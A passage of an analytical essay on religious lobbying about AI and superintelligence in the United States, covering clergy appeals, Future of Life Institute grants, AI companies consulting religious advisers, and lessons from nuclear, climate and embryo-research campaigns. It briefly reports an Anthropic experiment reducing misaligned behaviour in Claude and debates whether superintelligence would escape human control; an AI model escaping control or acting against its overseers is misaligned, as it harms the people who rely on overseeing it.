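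The potential is large because white evangelicals make up about a quarter of American voters. Suppose that 2 percent of them switched parties over AI. They would be

0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005,

or half a percent of the electorate, and since each of them takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, the gap between the parties would change by a full point. That would decide some close races. Trump's own supporters are also divided. More than 60 of his allies, including Bannon, asked him in May 2026 to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release (Axios). Clergy who want something similar would have company on the right.

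However, the elections of November 2026 showed little sign of such a shift. Coxon's resignation had alarmed the country only two months before, but AI was rarely the headline issue, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers, but a survey reported in *Christianity Today* in late October showed white evangelical support for Republicans holding steady, so any widespread anger at the administration over AI had not changed how they planned to vote.

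The lobbying also appears to come more from a few offices than from large numbers of people. The National Association of Evangelicals or its president took part in five of the 12 appeals in the table, and the US bishops made four others. Toscano and Littlejohn are well placed to notice growing interest, but they also run the network that hopes to benefit from it. The personhood statement had several times as many signatures as the letter of November 2025. This may reflect growing interest, or only that very few churchgoers want computers to count as persons.

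Those who join often take on no obligations. According to a draft web page for The Alliance for Secure AI's *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, a coalition with Grayston as its founding voice, membership obliges pastors to "nothing beyond what you choose". They need not raise money or speak in public, and may just receive a digest that takes five minutes a month to read. This is a sensible way to recruit busy people, and some who start with the digest may later do more. But the number of members will be almost no guide to how many would give up a day to help.

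Movements often begin with letters, and a year and a half is not long. The evidence so far fits a small, competent religious lobby that has asked its large, worried audience to do very little. Delaware may be the first chance to see how that audience would respond. If lawmakers introduce the bill on AI-run companies in 2027, they will probably hold hearings in Dover, and the bishops and pastors who signed the statement could ask their members to attend.

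## The part played by campaign groups and AI companies

Secular groups that campaign on AI safety helped with some of this lobbying, and AI companies have been inviting clergy to advise them. Without either, religious communities would still have argued about AI, but probably much less about superintelligence.

Several religious bodies took up AI on their own. Southern Baptists published principles on AI in 2019, Conservative Judaism's law committee ruled on robots the same year, and Hasidic rabbis banned chatbots in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's earliest listed events with religious thinkers came later, in July 2024.

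At a Vatican forum in October 2024, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, urged the Catholic Church to draw a clear line between helpful AI tools and a "digital god" that people could lose control of, according to the institute. Evangelical leaders drew much the same line in their letter to Trump in May 2025, as did the drafters of the Rome appeal in September 2025. Tegmark took part in launching the letter and drafting the appeal. Some believers had objected to superintelligence earlier, such as the Christianity Today writer who compared it to Babel in 2020, but they wrote as individuals.

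### The Future of Life Institute's religious programme

William Jones leads the programme, which has held or supported meetings on four continents. The table shows four of them.

| Meeting | Who took part | The institute's role |
|---|---|---|
| Vatican, October 2024 | Participants in the Builders AI Forum | Tegmark spoke on a panel |
| Abuja, November 2024 | Leaders from the Christian Council of Nigeria and the Muslim body Jama'atu Nasril Islam | Co-organised the meeting |
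| Nairobi, July 2025 | 25 African bishops and archbishops from several denominations | Supported the meeting, and Jones led sessions |
| Salt Lake City, November 2025 | Latter-day Saint scholars, technologists and leaders, including Gerrit W. Gong | Funded the group that coordinated it, and Jones gave the welcome |

The Abuja meeting ended with a communiqué, which two Nigerian newspapers covered. The participants agreed that religious leaders should help steer AI in Nigeria through education and governance, a much milder position than calling for a ban on superintelligence.

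Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative that explores what AI means for the faith's doctrine and practice, coordinated the Salt Lake City meeting. The Future of Life Institute's grant notice, *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026), lists $174,000 in support for the initiative. A further project will fund a conference, work towards a "Magna Carta of AI" and set up a multifaith council in Utah.

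That project is one of 16 in a round of religious grants described in the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects*. The institute offered up to $1.5 million in total. If it awarded the full amount, the average grant would be about $94,000, roughly enough to employ one person for a year. The recipients include The Gospel Coalition, the Catholic media organisation New Polity, Orthodox and Islamic scholars, a Reform Jewish project for rabbis and a network of around 350 churches from more than 120 countries.

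Applicants had to name "red lines", uses of AI that they consider totally unacceptable. The institute let each group choose its own but offered the evangelicals' letter and the Rome appeal as examples. It barred recipients from spending the money on lobbying. Under American law, a charity's preaching against superintelligence generally doesn't count as lobbying, but urging people to write to Congress in support of a particular bill usually does. A recipient that wanted to campaign for the Sanders and Casar bill would therefore have needed other money.

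The Future of Life Institute has also funded a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at an institute that studies marriage and child well-being, according to its *2025 Grants*. The description fits the Institute for Family Studies, which polled voters on pre-emption and where Michael Toscano works. If that was the recipient, the Future of Life Institute has funded an organisation central to the religious lobbying of Congress, though the grant was not necessarily for lobbying.

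### A course for churches and mosques

The programme's most direct attempt to reach ordinary believers is a course on AI. AI and Faith, which advises technology companies on ethics, developed it with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy research group. They chose non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California, and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, because these areas have large religious communities and many technology companies, according to IST's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). The Future of Life Institute supported the project and probably paid for it with a $242,981 grant to IST in July 2025, three months before the launch (Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025)).

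*Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, by AI and Faith and IST, offers separate Christian and Muslim courses of five units each, with guides for discussion leaders. The Christian course would take a group five to ten hours, and the Muslim course at least seven and a half. Eight local partners tried out the materials, including Lake Avenue Church in Pasadena, Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland and Zaytuna College, a Muslim college in Berkeley. Their feedback helped to set the recommended length of each unit. The finished materials have been online since the autumn of 2026.

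In the last unit, participants decide how to apply what they have learned. The organisers expect members of the same group to reach different conclusions, and they encourage people to join discussions of AI policy as well as talk about it at home.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the course or the rest of the programme. It is too early to evaluate the 2026 grants, since the institute planned to choose recipients in May and wanted early results within a year. But the Abuja meeting took place two years ago, and its organisers could by now have asked whether participants went home and taught anyone about AI.

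A useful evaluation of the course would measure its effect on what members know, believe and do, as well as whether they enjoyed it. The organisers could recruit several dozen congregations, pick half at random to take the course first, and question members of both halves before the rest began. Any difference between the halves would probably be due to the course. If the first group had learned how AI works but still disagreed about what to do, the course would have informed them without enlisting them in a cause.

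### Do campaigners inform clergy or script them?

Most clergy lack the time and training to follow AI research, and few denominations employ anyone to do it for them. Someone therefore has to explain the technology to them, and companies that sell AI have reasons to make it sound safe. On this view, the institute gives religious leaders the knowledge and money to reach their own conclusions. Perrigo saw the May 2025 letter as a sign of growing ties between groups that already shared some worries.

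The guest essays on the institute's website support this view. Pandya was hopeful about AI, Kalman would consider some level of personhood for machines, and Chaudhary objected to the question the series was meant to answer. None of them called for a ban on superintelligence, though the institute could have chosen writers who would. The Haridwar meeting, which the institute helped to organise, is not known to have produced such a demand either.

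A funder can still influence people through its choice of subject. In Nairobi, Jones led the African bishops in discussing the threats of a race to artificial general intelligence. In DeLashmutt's survey of Anglican colleges, leaders from poorer countries more often raised cost and access. The bishops might have spent the two days on those problems, or on jobs, if they had planned the meeting alone.

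Some campaigners write material for pastors to use. The Alliance for Secure AI, a secular group, offers pastors an eight-week Bible study and a handbook with sermon starters and a benediction, according to its draft web page. A congregation would probably want to know if a campaign group had drafted part of the sermon, even though pastors have always borrowed sermon material and can ignore what they dislike.

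Funders may also have influence without changing anyone's mind. The Future of Life Institute asks for red lines, which attracts groups that already want limits on AI, and its money makes them more prominent. Even if every recipient is sincere, lawmakers who hear mainly from them would overestimate how many believers agree. This seems more likely than funders dictating what religious leaders say, since a church leader has little reason to risk his reputation for a grant of this size.

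Believers also seek help that campaigners do not pay for. The University of Notre Dame's Institute for Ethics and the Common Good received more than 160 applications for small grants on faith and AI. The money comes from Lilly Endowment, a foundation that has long supported religious work. Recipients, including a parish and several secondary schools, must use Notre Dame's own Christian framework, so this funding also shapes the work it supports.

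If groups with Lilly money began to oppose superintelligence as well as those funded by the Future of Life Institute, the idea would be spreading without the institute's help. If only the institute's recipients did, researchers would need to know what those recipients believed before they applied. The institute could test whether its grants changed their views by comparing them with applicants it narrowly turned down, though 16 projects are few for such a test. Publishing early drafts of joint letters, with the names of those who wrote them, would also help, as would tracking which projects continue after the money runs out.

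### The Rome Call

Technology companies were working with the Vatican well before the institute's programme began. On 28 February 2020, Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with the Pontifical Academy for Life, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister. They endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and the technology company Cisco signed in 2024. Buddhist and Shinto leaders also signed the Rome Call, in Hiroshima in July 2024.

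The Rome Call has no inspectors or penalties, so its effect has to be judged by what the companies that signed it did next. Its drafters had singled out facial recognition as needing regulation, and IBM and Microsoft both restricted their sales of it in June 2020. But Amazon, which had not signed, did the same that month, and the George Floyd protests explain all three decisions better than the Rome Call does.

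Signing the Rome Call also did not commit a company to caution about superintelligence. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI seven months before signing, and in November 2025 it set up a team to build what it calls "humanist superintelligence". Neither step clearly breaks the Rome Call, because its six principles cover how AI should treat people and set no limit on how capable it may become.

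The joint statement that Christian and Jewish leaders signed in Rome in October 2025 has a similar gap. The American Security Foundation convened the signers, who included Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. According to Kim, they agreed on the principles of accuracy, transparency, privacy, security and "the common good of human dignity". Most of these closely resemble principles that Microsoft and IBM had accepted five years earlier. Kim calls the statement "only a beginning", and the group met again in Athens in May 2026 to develop and apply the principles.

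Kim and Moore had signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence, published the day before the Rome statement. They could consistently support both, but they backed a ban when one organisation drafted the text and five general principles when another convened the meeting. This suggests that the organiser has a good deal of influence over what religious leaders ask for. Their signatures are therefore a poor guide to what they most want, and asking them privately before anyone shows them a draft would be a better way to find out.

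### Anthropic's religious advisers

When Pope Leo presented his encyclical in May 2026, Chris Olah of Anthropic told the audience, "These are not questions a lab can answer." Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) reports that Olah thought such questions had been part of religious traditions "for millennia". Anthropic had already been consulting religious thinkers for some months.

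About 15 people from religious communities met Anthropic in late March to discuss its "constitution", a document of some 29,000 words on how its chatbot, Claude, should behave. Anthropic uses the document in training, for example by having Claude criticise and revise its own answers against it. The company cannot write a rule for every situation, so it wants to give Claude a good character, and religions have long experience of forming character in people. By late April the talks had widened to include Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Latter-day Saints and Greek Orthodox Christians, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*.

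Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic also attended a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable that a Geneva-based interfaith group organised in New York that spring. The group's partner Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive, hopes that religious groups will eventually agree on norms that companies will follow (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026)).

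It will be hard to agree on such norms, because religions contradict one another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. But if one religion permits something and another forbids it, neither would recognise the average as a moral position. Weighting by number of followers would also give Sikhs about a hundredth of the influence of Christians. The anthropologist Webb Keane told the Associated Press that people conventionally think of religion as a rule book. He warned that training AI on this view could distort faiths whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics.

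Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes an experiment that drew on a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. The company's staff and the scholars discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. The staff then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before taking a consequential step. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour became markedly less common in several internal tests.

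Anthropic does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from stopping to think. It could test this by giving some copies of Claude a tool that makes them pause but returns only neutral text. The idea for the reminder came from scholars of character formation, so it shows that Anthropic acts on some outside advice, but not that a church has changed Claude's values.

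Despite consultation, Anthropic still departs from Catholic teaching on at least one question that matters to Catholics. The Church teaches that a machine has no inner life, but Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, does not rule out that Claude already has some kind of consciousness (Business Report (2026)).

### Influence or softened opposition?

Brian Patrick Green, who took part in the March talks, rejects the charge that Anthropic is "ethics washing", or using religion to improve its image. He told Scientific American that the company seemed sincere, and that religious thinkers would quickly notice if it were not. Business Report quotes Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame who also met the company, as saying that a year earlier she would not have called Anthropic a company that cares about religious ethics.

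They may well be right that the company is sincere, but it could still ignore the advice it receives. Green recalled people at his meeting wondering what to do with the information they had gathered. Anthropic chooses whom to invite and what to change, and it has not named the 15 or more religious and cross-cultural groups it consulted. Such consultation falls well short of what Leo asks for, because he objects to a few people deciding what AI systems should value, however good their advisers are.

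The talks also mostly concern how an AI system should behave, which assumes that someone will build it. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the Associated Press that people need to ask "whether we want to be building these things at all". Shields argues that regulation cannot keep up with AI. If clergy come to see voluntary norms as a substitute for law, the talks will have weakened the case for the strong legislation that Leo wants.

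Four mainline Protestant denominations with about 12 million members met in Nashville in August 2026 to discuss AI. Chloe Lubinski, whom Deseret News describes as a spiritual director at Anthropic, took part in a session on how to respond with courage and faith instead of fear. Contrasting courage and faith with fear is a little unfair to people who want to stop AI development, because it invites others to see them as frightened. Lubinski's presence did not prevent a Lutheran speaker from criticizing AI and arguing that churches should remain "places of friction", because people grow through slow and difficult work that AI makes unnecessary.

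The campaigners and the companies also draw on some of the same people. Green sits on the steering committee of the course for churches and mosques, as does Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI (Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026)). Anthropic also consulted Greg Cootsona, who runs AI and Faith. This overlap makes it less likely that either side controls these people, but it means that several projects may represent a fairly small circle of experts.

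The American Catholic bishops offer the best test so far. Their administrative committee met representatives of technology firms on 16 September, just before some of the bishops lobbied at the Capitol, and discussed how the Church could contribute to the "moral foundation" of AI models, according to USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two months later, their new task force urged regulation and worker protections, according to Crux's *US Catholic bishops’ new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026).

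Meeting the companies did not silence the bishops. But the bishops had already been asking for AI rules for more than a year, and some AI companies say they want regulation too, so the companies may have had little reason to change the bishops' minds. A harder test would be whether the bishops would support a bill the companies oppose, such as one that limited how capable their models could become.

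It would be easier to judge whether religious advisers have influence if Anthropic published their main recommendations, including those it rejected, and said what it changed. A change that cost the company money, such as delaying a model, would be stronger evidence than a new sentence in its constitution. Researchers could study whether consultation softens opposition by recording what religious leaders ask of governments before and after they meet a company, and comparing them with leaders who held similar views but were not invited. Without the earlier record, researchers could not tell whether the meeting had softened an adviser's views or the company had invited him because they were already mild.

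## What happened with nuclear weapons, climate and embryo research

Most religious objections to AI are less than ten years old, so it is too early to know what they will lead to. American churches objected to nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and research on human embryos long enough ago for the results to be clear. They won a lasting legal limit only on embryo research, and many of their members use in vitro fertilization, which also destroys embryos.

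### The Challenge of Peace

In May 1983 the US National Conference of Catholic Bishops voted 238 to 9 for *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter denouncing nuclear war, according to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*. In the letter, the bishops wrote that they could see no situation in which starting a nuclear war would be justified. They accepted deterrence, the policy of keeping nuclear weapons to discourage attack, only as a temporary step towards disarmament.

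The bishops also asked for immediate agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. This request was much more precise than Pope Leo's call for slower AI development, because anyone could tell whether the two countries had complied.

However, the bishops told Catholics that such specific judgments were "not binding in conscience", though they deserved serious attention. A Catholic who built warheads could therefore keep his job and his standing in the Church. In 1981, Bishop Leroy Matthiesen of Amarillo, Texas, had already asked more of workers at the nearby Pantex plant, which assembled the country's nuclear warheads. He urged them to consider resigning, but almost none resigned.

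### Churches in the freeze campaign

The bishops joined a movement that was already large. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, had proposed that both superpowers freeze their arsenals. The United Presbyterian Church endorsed her proposal in 1981, according to the Presbyterian Historical Society's *The nuclear freeze*. The Southern Baptist Convention supported a freeze in 1982, according to the Center for American Progress. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that every major American religious body except the fundamentalist denominations eventually supported a freeze.

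On 12 June 1982 about a million people marched to a rally in New York's Central Park. The freeze was on the ballot in ten states and the District of Columbia, and voters approved it everywhere except Arizona. Some 800 town meetings and 17 state legislatures also backed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*

Churches provided the campaign with members, meeting rooms and respectability, but a secular researcher had written its demand. The movement may have influenced the bishops as much as they influenced it. In one year, the number of American bishops who belonged to Pax Christi, a Catholic peace organisation, rose from 17 to 54 (Time's *Nuclear pacifists question the “just war” theory*).

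The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution the day after the bishops approved their letter, but that autumn the Senate rejected the idea. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states. The superpowers never agreed to a freeze.

The campaign may still have had an effect. The Christian magazine Sojourners credits it with pushing Reagan towards milder language and support for arms control. In 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted such a treaty for his own reasons, so it is hard to say how much the marchers contributed.

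### A brief change in Catholic opinion

In the General Social Survey, new samples of Americans are regularly asked whether their country spends too much on the military. Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, found that the share of Catholics who said yes rose by about 20 percentage points between 1983 and 1984. The question does not mention nuclear weapons, but the bishops had also criticised military spending.

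*Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (Wald, 1992) describes the change in Catholic opinion as "sharp but short-lived". The letter probably did influence people, because the change was strongest among Catholics closely tied to their church, who had historically been more nationalistic than other Catholics. But in a 1985 Gallup poll, Catholics were only 5 percentage points more likely than Protestants to think defence spending was too high, about the same gap as before the letter.

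One reason may be that few Catholics heard about the letter in church. In the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10 percent of parishioners learned of it from the pulpit. Four years after it was published, fewer than a third of American Catholics said they were familiar with it. In a 1989 survey that Wald cites, 28 percent of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, while more than 70 percent had received guidance from clergy on abortion. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann had warned in Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* that the letter would have little long-term effect if it was filed away.

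### What *Laudato Si'* changed

Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, his encyclical on the environment, on 18 June 2015, and visited the United States that September. Researchers had prepared to study the encyclical's effect, so the evidence is much better than for the bishops' letter.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change* describes telephone surveys of 1,381 people in the week before the encyclical's publication and 1,374 in the two weeks after. People who had heard of the encyclical were no more worried about climate change overall than people who had not, but they were more divided. Liberals who knew of it were more worried than other liberals, and conservatives who knew of it were less worried than other conservatives. The same was true among Catholics. Conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical also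 rated the pope as less credible on climate change.

This does not prove that the encyclical divided people, because people who follow politics closely tend to hold stronger partisan views and are also more likely to have heard of an encyclical. The researchers controlled for use of liberal and conservative media, which removes only part of this problem.

A second project surveyed the same people in spring 2015 and again in October, after the pope's visit. The George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *The Francis Effect* (2015) concludes that Francis made Americans, especially Catholics, more engaged with global warming. The share of Catholics who were certain it was happening rose from 31 to 44 percent, according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015). Among all Americans it rose by 6 points, so loyalty to the pope was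 probably not the only cause.

Other answers hardly changed. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, reports that the share of Catholics who blamed human activity for global warming stayed at about 56 percent, although Francis had stressed this point. Half of the Catholics said he had not influenced their views at all. The sample included only 222 Catholics, so the true changes could have been several points larger or smaller.

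*Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?* (Schonfeld and Winter-Levy, 2020) found a clearer effect among Catholics who attended Mass every week, whose support for action on climate change grew more than other people's. Those who became surer that warming was real also became more supportive, but coming to see it as a religious issue made little difference. The study suggests that a pope who wants a new policy should first convince people of the facts.

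The two projects' findings can both be right, because Annenberg's interviews ended before most churchgoers had heard much about the encyclical. Landrum (2022) reviewed the research and found small, possibly temporary increases in concern, and different reactions from liberals and conservatives.

Later surveys suggest that little of the change lasted. In 2022, 57 percent of Catholics considered climate change an extremely or very serious problem, the same share as among all Americans. The figure was 82 percent among Catholic Democrats and 25 percent among Catholic Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *The pope is concerned about climate change*. In December 2023, a third of Catholics had heard of *Laudato Si'* (Kramarek (2024)). Three quarters felt morally responsible for doing what they could about climate change, but on average they ranked the environment fourteenth of 15 national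 problems.

### From concern to action on climate

Concern did lead some people to act. Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues analysed the same panel as Schonfeld and Winter-Levy in *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans* (2017). Among people already worried about climate change, those who had heard more of the pope's message became more likely to reward companies for climate-friendly behaviour and more willing to join a campaign.

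The researchers found no reliable effect on whether people contacted government officials. The estimate was in the same direction, but only 8 percent of Americans had contacted a legislator about global warming in the previous year, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. The pope seems to have helped most with actions that people could take while shopping.

Pope Francis had even less success with a measure that would cost people money. In an Italian experiment reported in *Pope Francis, climate message, and meat tax*, quoting him did not make Catholics significantly more willing to accept a tax on meat. Very religious people supported the tax slightly less when the argument came from him.

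### Bishops and priests who said little

Francis depended on bishops and priests to pass on his teaching. Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke collected 12,077 columns that American bishops wrote for their official diocesan publications between June 2014 and June 2019 (*Most US Catholic bishops kept silent on Francis' climate change push*, Religion News Service, 2021). Only 93 columns, or 0.8 percent, mentioned climate change. Of the 201 bishops, 148 never mentioned it in their columns.

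The columns came from 171 dioceses, an average of about 71 per diocese over those five years. There was roughly one mention of climate change for every two dioceses, and only nine columns named a specific climate policy, such as the Paris Agreement. When bishops discussed the encyclical, they mentioned abortion as often as climate change, though Francis had referred to abortion once and to climate change 24 times.

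The researchers suspect that the bishops' conservative politics made them reluctant to discuss climate change, but acknowledge that their data cannot prove it. Bishops may also have raised the subject in sermons or meetings, but Catholics did not hear much about it at Mass. In Pew's 2022 survey, 41 percent of those who attended at least monthly said sermons never discussed climate change, and 8 percent said they often did.

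Clergy can also stay silent about a danger they believe in. Boston College's *Climate silence* describes a survey of 1,600 American religious leaders, nearly 90 percent of whom accepted that humans cause climate change. About half had never raised it with their congregations. When churchgoers learned how many leaders shared this belief, they reported taking more steps to limit climate change, according to Sojourners' *Pastors Believe in Climate Change. Why Don't They Preach About It?* Clergy may keep quiet because they wrongly assume that they are alone in this belief.

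### Embryo research and the federal budget

Opponents of embryo research had more success. The Catholic Church teaches that people must treat a human embryo as a person from conception, and many evangelicals agree. Studying early embryos or taking stem cells from them usually destroys the embryos. These believers see that as killing a human being, whatever the research might cure.

From 1980 the US government funded no research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body. The rules required an ethics board to approve each project, and the government had let the board lapse. Congress dropped the requirement in 1993, and the following year an expert panel recommended paying for some embryo research.

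Republicans then won control of Congress. In 1995 Representatives Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker added a paragraph to a spending bill, which President Clinton signed in January 1996. The Dickey-Wicker amendment bars the health department from paying to create human embryos for research, or for research that destroys them. Catholic bishops, evangelicals and anti-abortion groups have defended it ever since, and Congress has renewed it every year. Its supporters only have to keep one paragraph in a large bill that both parties need.

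The limit also applies only to federal money. In 1998 scientists in Wisconsin used private funds to produce the first human embryonic stem cells. Government lawyers then decided that the amendment did not stop federally funded scientists from studying such cells once somebody else had destroyed the embryo. In 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding only for cells that already existed, and he later vetoed two bills to relax this policy. California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, and President Obama reversed Bush's policy in 2009. Religious opponents slowed and complicated the research but did not stop it.

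### IVF and contraception

Fertility clinics also destroy embryos. They often create more than a patient needs, freeze the rest and eventually discard many of them. The Catholic Church has rejected IVF since 1987, even for married couples who use their own eggs and sperm. In 2024 the Southern Baptist Convention urged couples to use only reproductive technologies that respect the life of the embryo.

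Most members of these churches do not object to IVF. In a national poll in the spring of 2024, 63 percent of white evangelicals and 65 percent of Catholics called access to it a good thing. In February of that year, Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law, and several clinics stopped treatment. Alabama is one of the most religious states in the country, but its overwhelmingly Republican legislature gave the clinics legal protection within three weeks.

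The same gap between teaching and behaviour exists for contraception. In federal survey data from 2006 to 2008, about 98 percent of Catholic women who had ever had sex had used a method the Church forbids. Many may have done so only once or before they became devout, but the figure was almost the same as for other women.

The difference between embryo research and IVF is easier to explain by what objectors give up than by doctrine, which gives the embryo the same moral status in a laboratory as in a clinic. A churchgoer who opposes federal funding for embryo research gives up a possible future cure, while an infertile couple who refuse IVF may give up having a child.

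### Five conditions for a movement

The table compares the cases on five conditions that might help a religious objection become a movement.

| Condition | Nuclear freeze | Climate after 2015 | Limits on embryo research | Refusing IVF and contraception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific demand | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Organisations ready to act | Yes | Some | Yes, the anti-abortion movement | Few |
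| Local clergy repeat the message | Seldom | Seldom | Often, as part of teaching on abortion | Seldom |
| Fits members' party loyalties | For Democrats | For Democrats | For Republicans | For neither party |
| Low personal cost | Yes, for most people | To hold an opinion, but not to change how one lives | Yes, for most people | No |
| Result | Huge protests but no freeze | Small and mostly temporary change in opinion | Federal limit since 1996 | Most members ignore the teaching |

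Embryo research is the only case that meets all five conditions, at least for Republicans, and the only one in which religious groups won a lasting law. The table also suggests that a clear demand is not enough, as with the Church's very clear teaching on contraception. But four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and someone else might fill in a few cells of the table differently.

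### How AI compares

The Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, is about as simple as the freeze campaign's proposal that both superpowers halt new nuclear weapons. But a freeze would have been easier to verify, because satellites could count missile silos and instruments could detect most nuclear tests, while there is no agreed way to recognise superintelligence before it exists. A limit on the computing power that a company may use to train one model would be easier to check than a prohibition, since the largest data centres are hard to hide, but religious leaders have not demanded such a limit.

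Religious groups are less organised on AI than the anti-abortion movement was on embryo research. Between the Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling and the Dickey-Wicker amendment, that movement had more than 20 years to build offices, mailing lists and friendships in Congress. Religious lobbying on AI comes from a few offices and is less than two years old. If Hubinger is right that AI could kill everyone within a decade, churches do not have 20 years to build similar organisations.

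Anti-abortion groups could take up the cause themselves, since human extinction would kill the unborn too, but they would first have to believe in the danger. Everyone agrees that embryo research destroys embryos, and the dispute is over whether this is wrong. With superintelligence, the main dispute is about whether the machine would escape control, as Mohler's doubts show, and in this respect AI is more like climate change. If Schonfeld and Winter-Levy's finding also applies to AI, a pastor would win more support for a ban by explaining why researchers are worried than by preaching about Babel.

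It is not yet clear how often local clergy will talk about AI. Few pastors feel comfortable teaching about new technology, but they may find AI easier to raise than climate change because church members already ask them about it. Researchers could repeat Danielsen's study with the columns bishops have written since Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. If fewer than one column in a hundred mentioned AI, bishops would probably be responding to the encyclical much as they did to *Laudato Si'*. The researchers should also record what the bishops ask readers to do, because a warning about students cheating with chatbots doesn't build support for a ban on superintelligence.

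AI's greatest advantage over climate change as a cause is that Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about it. This could change. In the late 1990s, similar shares of both parties thought that global warming had begun, and their views diverged after those of politicians did. President Trump wants rapid AI development, and the best-known bill to ban superintelligence comes from a democratic socialist, so Republicans could come to see opposition to AI as a left-wing cause.

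American Catholics' views of Leo are also becoming more partisan. According to Pew Research Center, 78 percent still view him favourably. But the Jesuit magazine America (2026) reports favourable views among 84 percent of Catholics who lean Democratic and 72 percent of those who lean Republican. The gap has grown from 5 points in the summer of 2025 to 12. Conservative Catholics who distrust him may discount his warnings about AI, as many did with Francis's warnings about the climate. Evangelical leaders who support Trump could reach Republicans that Leo cannot, if they were willing to disagree with the president in public.

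How much churchgoers would have to give up depends on what their churches ask for. Giving up chatbots is like giving up contraception, because both are immediately useful and people can use them without anyone at church knowing. Most pastors already use AI, so few are in a position to demand that others stop. Supporting a ban on superintelligence is more like supporting the nuclear freeze, because most churchgoers would keep everything they have now, including their chatbots.

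Patients' groups and Nancy Reagan, Ronald Reagan's widow, campaigned for embryonic stem cell research because they expected it to cure diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. They helped persuade majorities in both chambers of Congress to support it, and only Bush's vetoes stopped the legislation. AI companies promise many more cures, as well as economic growth, and millions of Americans own shares in them through retirement funds. A campaign against superintelligence would have to convince people who hope for these benefits that AI tools can deliver most of them, as Johnnie Moore believes.

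Withholding federal money, which worked against embryo research, would also be much less effective against AI. University scientists depend heavily on federal grants, so Congress could hold back a whole field by refusing to fund it. But the leading AI companies get most of their money from private investors. A paragraph in a spending bill might keep the government from funding superintelligence, but to stop the companies, Congress would have to pass a law forbidding them to build it.
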